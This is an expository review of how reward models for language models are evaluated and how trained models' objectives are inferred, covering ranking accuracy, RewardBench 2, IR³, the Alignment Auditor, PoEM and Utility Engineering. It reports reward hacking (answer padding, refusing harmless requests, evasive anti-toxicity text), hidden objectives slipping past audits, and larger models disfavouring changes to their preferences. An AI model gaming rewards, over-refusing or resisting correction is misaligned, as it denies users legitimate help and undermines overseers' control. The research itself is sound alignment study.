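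The hardest requirement to meet is access to the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recommends distance measures for datasets that contain it, and those come mostly from simulators and games. Even there, the reward in the code may not match what people want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for making a humanoid walk or crawl, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted a policy that hops along facing backwards, and it got a comparable score.

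Gleave and colleagues suggest that without a true reward, one can still compare learned rewards with each other and look for clusters, on the grounds that a result several methods reach independently is more likely to be right. That independence is doubtful for language models, since their reward models often share training data and a base model, and would share the resulting mistakes. Developers do have many human choices between pairs of answers. These choices show which answer people preferred but not by how much, which is too little information to compute any of these distances, so developers mostly grade a reward model by how often it ranks two answers the way people did.

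## Judging a language model's reward signal by how it ranks answers

Ranking accuracy is the share of test cases in which a reward model gives its highest score to the answer that people preferred. Each case has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and one or more rejected answers y₁⁻, …, y_K⁻. For a set S of cases,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r_P)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\Big[\,r_P(x,y^+)>\max_k r_P(x,y_k^-)\Big]$$

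Here r_P is the proxy reward, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give 50 per cent with one rejected answer and 25 per cent with three. An evaluator needs only a record of people's choices, not the true reward. The arbitrary level of a reward model's scores on each prompt doesn't affect the result, because the measure compares only answers to the same prompt.

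### Ranking whole trajectories

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, apply the same idea to trajectories. A person ranks some runs, the evaluator ranks the same runs by their return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only for the person. A language model's answer is treated as a trajectory of one step. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so a pairwise accuracy of 75 per cent gives a coefficient of 0.5. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) formulates the measure for datasets of pairwise preferences, the form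 in which language-model developers collect them.

Positive rescaling never changes the coefficient. Potential shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the two runs in each pair start from the same situation or the same distribution of situations, much as the two answers in an accuracy test share a prompt.

In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, driving safely has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of safe driving and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would not. The reward and most people agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It would also be 0.67 if a crash had a return of −1 or −89, because the order of the four options stays the same as long as that return is above −90. The coefficient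 therefore shows that the reward penalises crashes too little, but not by how much.

The coefficient can still be useful. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a game on a four-by-four grid. They picked the one that led to the better-performing policy 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's own performance measure, which is less noisy than a person's judgement. Twelve varied trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200 did. That is encouraging for such a small game, but we can infer little from it about the space of possible answers to a prompt.

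When a prompt has many possible answers, a reward model can rank pairs of them with high accuracy and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers and a reward model ranks them all correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent, but a policy that fully optimises it gives the worst answer every time. Conversely, a reward model that puts the best answer first and the other 999 in reverse order has an accuracy of 0.2 per cent, but a policy that fully optimises it always gives the best answer.

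The choice of which actions to compare matters as much here as it does for distances between rewards. In the three-action world, proxy A orders two of the three pairs correctly and proxy B only one. Without the disastrous action, only one pair remains, and B orders it correctly while A does not, so A scores zero and B scores 100 per cent.

### How well benchmark scores predict the trained model

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and questions with several right answers. Most prompts have one good answer and three bad ones. About 70 per cent are real user questions that earlier benchmarks had not used.

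The first check of whether the benchmark scores predict anything used best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, the benchmark score correlated strongly (0.87) with performance on seven standard tests.

Benchmark scores were less closely related to results in training. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, even if both came from the same base model, or when the reward model had learned from different prompts. Some of the top scorers brought no improvement at all. Switching benchmarks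 would not have helped, since the 17 reward models' scores on five evaluations had correlations of 0.89 or more with each other. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

Other work mostly fits this pattern. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation, among the top reward models, between scores on the original RewardBench and results after training. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily produce a better chatbot, and how easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. Answers grew longer and longer in training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters, but their length stayed stable with one of 72 billion. For counselling dialogue, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation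 with best-of-n results of 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.70 for its own specialised benchmark, a gap too small to mean much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports that it predicts both best-of-n and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. Accuracy on one dataset had a correlation of only 0.37 with results after training, while a score that also checked the rationale had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies were all between 73 and 76 per cent, a narrow range that makes a correlation hard to detect, but the score that checked the rationale did separate the same models. A correct verdict reached for the wrong reason seems to be a poor guide to how a reward model will behave on new answers.

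Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, doubts that a general benchmark for reward models can work. A reward model for a particular product encodes the rules of the organisation behind it, such as which requests to refuse, so two such models may rank the same answers differently without either being wrong.

Accuracy predicts best-of-n results much better than training results because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while training also depends on their size and on which answers the policy already tends to give. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n.

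### Which answers gain probability

Training usually works by policy gradient: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update shifts probability towards answers that score above the policy's current average. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for a single prompt. The policy gives each answer y a number called a logit, and the answer's probability π(y) is proportional to the exponential of its logit. If the answers are unrelated, in the sense that adjusting one logit leaves the others alone, then

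$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}_t(y)=\pi_t(y)\,\big(r_P(y)-V_P(t)\big)$$

where V_P(t) is the policy's average proxy reward at training time t. An answer's logit therefore rises only if the answer scores above average, and rises quickly only if the answer is already fairly likely. When answers are related, each of the others adds a term of the same form multiplied by its similarity to y, so a well-scored answer pulls up its neighbours.

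This equation lets Shang and colleagues sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. Since V_P never falls during training on exact gradients, an answer that scores below the starting average keeps losing ground. It makes little difference whether a poor answer gets −0.2 or −0.9 when the average is 0. (If the underrated answer is the best one, of course, the error does matter.)

Errors on improbable answers are usually benign too, because the factor π(y) shrinks their effect. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set of answers Z, training on either gives policies within ε of each other up to time T, provided that the starting probability of Z is at most

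$$\frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

Δ is the largest error on Z, and B is the length of the longest feature vector (the list of numbers the model uses to represent an answer). The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of answers.

This guarantee weakens quickly as T grows. With B at 1, Δ at its maximum of 2 and ε at 0.01, the misjudged answers can have a starting probability of up to about one in two million if T is 1, but only one in 49 billion if T is 2. A small total variation can also allow serious harm. In the three-action example, policy Q is within 0.001 of the reference policy but loses 1.0 in expected reward, because it moves 0.001 of probability to the disaster. Shang and colleagues assume rewards between −1 and 1, which rules out disasters of that size and occasional enormous scoring errors.

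### How a mediocre answer traps training

Their most surprising result is that a wrong score can speed up learning. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. Suppose the policy starts with the probabilities below. The last two columns give the initial growth rate of each answer's probability, first for training on the true reward and then on a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1.

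| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Growth rate, true reward | Growth rate, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | −0.093 | +0.022 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | +0.264 | −0.004 |
| Each of 69 bad ones | 0.01 | −1 | −0.113 | +0.002 |

Under the true reward, the average score is −0.44. The best answer beats it by 1.44 and the mediocre one by 1.24, but the mediocre answer is thirty times as likely, so its logit rises about 26 times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer loses probability even though it has the highest score. As the mediocre answer takes over, the average approaches 0.8 and the best answer's lead over it shrinks to 0.2. The best answer's logit rises in proportion to this lead times its probability, which is now tiny, so training almost stops. This doesn't happen under the proxy, where only the best answer scores above the average.

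Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. If p is its starting probability, the time to reach near-optimal reward is at least of order p^(−14/13) under the true reward and at most of order p^(−1) under the proxy. Because these exponents are close, making the best answer a million times rarer only roughly triples the ratio between the two bounds, so the proof is better evidence that the delay exists than of how severe it gets. Similarity between answers also matters. If the model represents the best and mediocre answers as opposites, the policy may never reach the best one. If they are very similar, rewarding the mediocre answer may be the only way to get there.

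A reward signal can do harm even without reward hacking (raising the proxy reward without raising the true one). If a bad but likely answer gets a middling score, the policy can get stuck giving that answer. Shang and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small Qwen model to satisfy two formatting constraints at once, one of which was much easier than the other at the outset. When each constraint earned half credit, the model could end up learning only the easy one. When only full success earned credit, it learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Partial credit isn't always harmful, since both schemes worked when the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the outset.

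### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The logit equation also shows what happens if a policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score. Every difference from the average is then close to zero and hardly anything moves, even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the policy itself gives. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

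$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three answers in the same order as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. But if the policy gives each answer equally often, the first set has 1/2,500 of the variance, which makes this lower limit on training time about 14 times as long. A developer could raise the variance by multiplying all the scores, so Razin and colleagues first put reward models on a common scale. Even then, the variance can still be low if a reward model spreads its scores over answers the policy rarely gives and scores the likely ones about the same.

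The main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, including one built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, and one was designed to be accurate and slow, which lowers the correlation with accuracy. The policy improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned proxies worked better than training on the true reward itself.

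That lead may not last. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Higher variance helps a policy increase the proxy reward, even if the proxy is inaccurate. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward for every starting model, but it was inaccurate, so those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

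### Counting only the errors that matter

Shang and colleagues use their classification to correct ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since training would make those answers less likely anyway. For example, if the preferred answer scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.3 and the policy's own answers 0.5 on average, plain accuracy counts an error but harm-aware accuracy does not. Computing harm-aware accuracy requires samples from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training.

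They tested it on four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, training each with 13 different reward models on the same prompts. A separate reward model served as the true reward, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, so "true" means agreement with another neural network. The correlations below come from the rounded figures in their tables. The last two columns compare the effect of one reward model, internlm2-1.8b, with that of the other twelve.

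| Starting model | Rank correlation with true gain, plain accuracy | Same, harm-aware | True gain with internlm2 | True gain with the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.11 | 0.4 | −1.95 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.97 | 2.01 to 2.26 |

Harm-aware accuracy does better than plain accuracy on the Llama models and makes almost no difference on the other two. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation needs to reach roughly 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the correlations here does. The results are also mixed for picking a single reward model. On the larger Llama model, choosing by plain accuracy loses 26 per cent of the best available gain, and choosing by harm-aware accuracy loses none. On OLMo, plain accuracy loses 16 per cent and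 harm-aware accuracy loses 22 per cent. Giving less weight to improbable answers, which the theory also recommends, did not help consistently.

The choice of test prompts made a larger difference. Accuracy predicted the gains much worse when it was measured on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, and its correlations with the gains turned negative. The reward model RM-Gemma-2B was right on 39 per cent of the benchmark's cases, the lowest of the 13, yet training with it produced the second-largest gains for both the larger Llama model and OLMo. Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any refinement of accuracy to work well.

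The reward model internlm2 has a plain accuracy of 82.8 per cent in every row, since the test cases are the same, and ranks in the middle of the 13 reward models on that measure. It was the best of them for OLMo but the worst for the other three starting models, two of which ended with a lower true reward than they started with. Razin and colleagues likewise found that the best of their public reward models changed with the starting model. The error in the objective was the same each time, so no measure of the objective alone could have predicted these outcomes. An evaluator would also need to know the starting policy and the training method.

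### The case for worst-case guarantees

A defender of distances between rewards can reply that they are meant to give a guarantee across training runs, not to predict the result of one. If training raised a language model's proxy reward, Skalse and colleagues' soundness theorem for STARC distances limits how far the true reward can have fallen, whatever the algorithm and starting point. Ranking accuracy gives no such guarantee, since the reward model with 99.8 per cent accuracy had a disastrous optimum.

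Much of the work on accuracy also concerns training speed. A reward model with low variance wastes computing time, but someone worried about harm can reasonably ignore this, because a policy that barely changes is rarely dangerous. The collapse of the smaller Llama model under internlm2 does matter to them, however, since it is the kind of event a worst-case limit is meant to cover.

A limit that holds for every starting policy is pessimistic. It has to be loose enough to allow that collapse, so it would also have been a reason not to use internlm2 on OLMo, where no other reward model did better.

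## Inferring what a trained language model is optimising

Training on rewards from internlm2 improved one language model and damaged others, so even a perfect description of the training reward would not be enough to determine what each model ended up optimising. Several research groups therefore look for a reward that would explain how a trained model behaves. For language models, the usual starting point is an equation relating rewards to probabilities, which holds exactly under assumptions that real training only approximates.

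### From probabilities back to rewards

Developers usually penalise a policy during training for moving away from a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage of training. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the standard objective, which for a single prompt x is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

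The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Now define a policy that reweights the reference by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

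Substituting this expression for the reward in the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The term with Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy, and training should end with it. The equation for r then gives an answer's training reward as β times the log-ratio of its probability under π* to its old probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

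Without the constant, the right-hand side is the model's implicit reward. To compute it, an auditor runs both models over an answer and adds up the differences in log-probability, token by token. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises one answer from 2 to 8 per cent while another answer to the same prompt stays at 5 per cent. The constant cancels, so the reward of the first answer must be higher by 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14. (Averaged over the trained model's own answers, the implicit reward is β times the KL divergence from the reference, so it is built from the same ingredients as the usual policy distance.)

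The identity returns the training reward only if the policy can take any distribution over answers, training reaches the exact optimum, and the auditor knows β and the reference policy. Real models have limited capacity and rarely reach the optimum, and some developers use no KL penalty. The calculation still produces a number in these cases, because any trained policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, but that reward may differ from the one the developers used.

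Some training methods also discard the size of the reward. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. If the worse of two answers scored 1 point lower on one prompt and 1,000 points lower on another, GRPO would give both prompts the same updates, so the log-ratios could not show which mistake was far worse. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of answers, takes into account only which answer in each pair was preferred.

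### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Every such method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's choices depend on its reward. For example, a method might assume that the agent always chooses the best action, or that the probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its expected return. The identity above is also a behavioural model, in which the agent starts from a reference policy and receives a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from it.

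Several rewards usually fit the same behaviour even when the behavioural model is right, because rescaling and potential shaping don't change which policy is optimal. For a model that gives one answer per prompt, the identity seems to remove this problem. Once the auditor has fixed β and the reference, the reward is determined up to a constant for each prompt.

But this only moves the ambiguity into the behavioural model. A language model that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time might have had a strong reward for correctness and a heavy penalty for moving away from the initial model, a weak reward and a light penalty, or a strong reward and too little training. An auditor could try to learn the reward and the behavioural model together, but Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that this always admits degenerate solutions. For example, an agent that maximises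 a reward behaves exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward.

This matters a great deal for predicting how the agent will act in new circumstances. Skalse and Abate point out that it matters little for imitating the agent, because any reward that reproduces the behaviour will do. They also cite experiments in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate one to smaller errors.

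### IR³: recovering a reward from paired answers

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recover a reward from answers alone, without access to either model's probabilities. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the starting model, and they teach a separate network R to pick out the trained model's answer:

$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ is from the trained model})=\frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_j \exp R(x,y_j)}$$

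The more often the trained model gives an answer, relative to the starting model, the more likely that answer is to be the right pick. The best scores for guessing are therefore the log-ratios in the identity, up to a constant for each prompt. β remains as an unknown overall scale.

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each of five public reward models and compared the recovered scores with the known ones. They claim in the introduction that the correlation was at least 0.89 in every configuration, but in their detailed results the rank correlations range from 0.81 to 0.89 and the ordinary correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. The recovered reward agreed with the known one on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs of answers.

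They also retrained the starting model on the recovered reward and compared the result with two simpler ways of copying the trained model.

| Policy | KL divergence to the trained model | Known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0458 | 2.15 |
| Imitating the trained model's answers | 0.0442 | 3.78 |
| Training on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 |
| DPO, preferring the trained model's answers | 0.018 | 4.52 |
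| Trained model | 0 | 4.55 |

The recovered reward restores 94 per cent of the gain in known reward but reduces the KL divergence by only about half. Imitation restores two-thirds of the gain and barely reduces the divergence. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the recovered reward is functionally equivalent to the original, which is fair for the reward the policies achieve but not for how similar the policies are.

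The second half of the method is meant to detect reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a few active features out of many, to split each recovered score into contributions from separate features. They then flag the features that contribute unusually much on known examples of hacking. They tried this on three kinds of hacking: over-optimising a synthetic proxy, padding answers, and refusing harmless requests. They found 22 features for padding, including restatement and needless caveats, and 19 for refusals, including stock refusal phrases and hedging.

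The hacking score based on the flagged features was higher for a random hacked answer than for a random clean one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for the proxy reward. Further training that penalised these features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent without weakening refusals of harmful ones. The main limitation is that the method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so it can explain a kind of hacking that someone has already noticed but is unlikely to find a new one.

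### The Alignment Auditor: a distribution over rewards

A single recovered reward hides how many others would have fitted as well. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, instead keep a probability distribution over rewards. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features φ(y), the numbers with which a language model represents a text, and that an answer y⁺ from the trained model usually scores above an answer y⁻ from the starting model:

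$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid\theta)=\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^{\top}[\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-)]\big)$$

Here θ is the list of weights, α is a fixed constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The method starts from a broad distribution over θ and updates it in five rounds, each using a different fifth of the data.

In the main experiment, small language models of up to 8 billion parameters learned to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the known reward. The distribution narrowed with every round. Bou and colleagues measure its width by the log-determinant of its covariance, which was −196 after single-round inference and −897 after five rounds for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. If θ has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in that model's representation, this difference means the weights' standard deviations are only about 16 per cent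 smaller on average.

The narrowing is also hard to interpret. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive at once or in five batches, so the gap must come from extra data or from the approximation used in each round. If it comes from the approximation, it is not evidence about the language model. A distribution can also narrow around the wrong answer if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features.

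The training test is more convincing. When Bou and colleagues trained the starting model on the average reward after one round, it learned to hack that reward, suppressing toxic words with evasive, repetitive and broken-off text. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the known reward did. Yet the rewards inferred after one round and after five were similarly accurate at telling the trained model's answers from the starting model's, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem with the first reward.

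### What a planted objective can test

In both experiments, the researchers trained a chosen objective into the model, so they could check what they recovered against it. The results show that an objective can be measured under favourable conditions, where the auditor has the starting model for comparison, knows which prompts matter, and is looking for something that changes ordinary answers. There would be little reason to trust a method elsewhere if it failed under these conditions.

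Passing is weaker evidence. Suppose a model pursues a hidden objective on one prompt in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the starting model. There is a 61 per cent chance that the objective would not show in any of 50,000 pairs of answers, about the number Beigi and colleagues needed for their best results. The known objective in these tests is also the training reward, so the tests do not cover the case that motivated this work, in which a model has learned some other goal that happened to score well in training.

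### Different rewards, similar policies

*PoEM* also tests how much of a reward survives in the policy it produces. Its main purpose is to predict the result of training on a new reward by combining models that have already had training on other rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, each on a different simple reward for qualities such as vocabulary diversity, formality or readability. They then compared the copies' log-ratios on 2,400 answers from the reference model and counted the independent directions in which they varied:

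$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Here p_i is the share of the variation along direction i. Two directions with equal shares count as 2, while two with shares of 90 and 10 per cent count as 1.4. By this count, the policies varied along about half as many directions as the rewards.

If the copies had reached their exact optima, their log-ratios would match their rewards up to scale and a constant for each prompt, and the two counts would be about equal. The gap is therefore evidence that the identity does not hold well for these models. Part of the reason may be that training lasted only 28 steps. Hamidieh and colleagues also suggest that the reference model may have only a few directions that are easy to amplify, whatever the reward.

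This makes it harder to infer objectives from behaviour. In another experiment, ten copies of a model were each trained on a different public reward model. At the median, nine of the policies explained 88 per cent of the variation in the tenth policy's log-ratios, but nine of the rewards explained only 50 per cent of the variation in the tenth reward. Much of what distinguished one reward from the others therefore had little effect on the policy. Those differences could still affect behaviour later, after more training or in a new situation.

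Chance in training can also hide a difference between rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues combined policies trained on five smaller reward models to imitate a policy trained on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was closer to that policy than a second policy trained on the larger reward model was. The rewards were similar, because the smaller reward models came from the same family as the larger one and had learned from the same preference data, but an auditor could still easily have attributed the second policy to a different reward.

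These results depend on which answers are used. For the ten public reward models, the gap narrowed to 6.1 directions against 8.0 when Hamidieh and colleagues used the trained models' own answers. For a set of four leading reward models, the gap appeared only on the reference model's answers. An auditor should therefore sample from the trained model as well, though Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a rare exploit missing from the sample could still greatly affect the policy.

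### The objective a model started with

Log-ratios measure only change, so they also miss anything the reference model already pursued. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues give a reason to worry about this in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025). They borrowed a psychological model of polite speech, in which a speaker weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right mix of the two. They asked language models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake, and inferred the weights from the replies.

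Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights through training, using two starting models, two sets of feedback data and two training methods. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the method did, so an auditor who examines only the changes from the last stage of training may miss most of the objective.

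### Utility Engineering: fitting utilities to stated choices

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and two universities took a more direct approach and simply asked models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and told them to choose one. They gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices:

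$$\Pr(\text{choose } x \text{ over } y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2)^{1/2}}$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and each have a variance of 1, the model should choose the first outcome 76 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Linear readouts of the models' internal activity also predicted the utilities, more accurately in larger models. Larger models had utilities more similar to one another's and were less favourable to future changes to their preferences.

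Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N units of a good as a·ln N + b. They used these fits to calculate exchange rates between goods, and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Small errors in the fitted utilities cause large errors in these rates, because the rate between two goods with the same slope a is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a).

### How stable the fitted utilities are

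Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices may not extend to new ones. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of 100 of the original outcomes, from worst to best, and compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, using newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

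A coherent model should choose an outcome at least as often each time that outcome improves. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences passed this test, and the rate for individual configurations ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. Larger models were not reliably better. Without reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25, 54 and 41 per cent, from smallest to largest. With reasoning, they scored 58, 74 and 59 per cent.

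The test is strict, since one small dip in six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that about 8 per cent of steps went the wrong way. A model whose choices don't respond to the improvements at all also passes, which may have helped Opus 4.6, the top scorer, whose choices changed little from version to version. A simple statistical model predicted the choices that Ajayi and colleagues held back, ranking them correctly about 92 per cent of the time. So the models' choices follow the quality of the outcomes, but not consistently enough for a single ranking to be exact.

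Context has a larger effect. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, embedded the same kind of choice in a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The outcomes stayed in roughly the same order, but the median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context when ranking countries, and the small Llama-3.1-8B was the least. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held under translation and rewording, but had not checked whether they held when the task changed.

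A defender could reply that a model writing a Reddit post chooses what suits the post, not what it prefers. That is plausible, particularly for the video script that Trhlik and colleagues also used, which the model has to write in the user's voice. But a deployed model is nearly always doing some task, so a preference that appears only without a task would be a poor guide to its behaviour. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that formatting also matters, since models' answers to a survey of values shifted significantly when only the order of the scale or the form of the reply changed.

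### Whether stated choices predict conduct

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by acting. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives in reply to general questions with its decisions in concrete scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured stated preferences. Even their open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, elicited statements about hypothetical situations. In reply to these questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60 per cent of the time.

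*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting procedure on seven models and predicted 94 per cent of the held-out choices, but it reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested fitted preferences against the last round of several games, where a player has no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself, which is a problem for measuring self-interest by asking models about their preferences.

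Models can show preferences in action despite these gaps. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models from ten providers to carry out the tasks they chose, and found that the models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. The size of the gap may also depend on how researchers ask, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues. But choosing between kinds of task is very different from making the high-stakes trade-offs that safety evaluators most want to understand.

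### Whether there is a stable objective to measure

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that emerge with scale. Ajayi and colleagues contrast this with an older view that a language model is a superposition of many possible characters and has no single identity. The evidence fits neither position well. A fitted ranking predicts a model's choices 94 per cent of the time, which would not happen if the model produced characters at random. But a model's exchange rates also change by a factor of 2.5 when the task changes from answering a question to writing an article, which is inconsistent with a single fixed objective.

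The two sides also see different risks. Mazeika and colleagues worry that a model's coherent values may be bad, and that a more capable model would pursue them more effectively. Ajayi and colleagues consider incoherence itself a danger, because nobody can trust an agent whose choices in one case don't help predict its choices in the next. An incoherent model is therefore no safer by default, although it matters later whether its errors are random or follow a pattern. Trhlik and colleagues found that the shifts between contexts did follow a pattern, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' method treats leftover inconsistency as noise.

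The broad order of a model's preferences seems stable enough to measure, but the trade-offs between them do not, and any choice that involves risk depends on those trade-offs. For example, we may know that a model prefers completing a task to doing nothing, and doing nothing to having an accident, without knowing how large a chance of an accident it would accept to complete the task.

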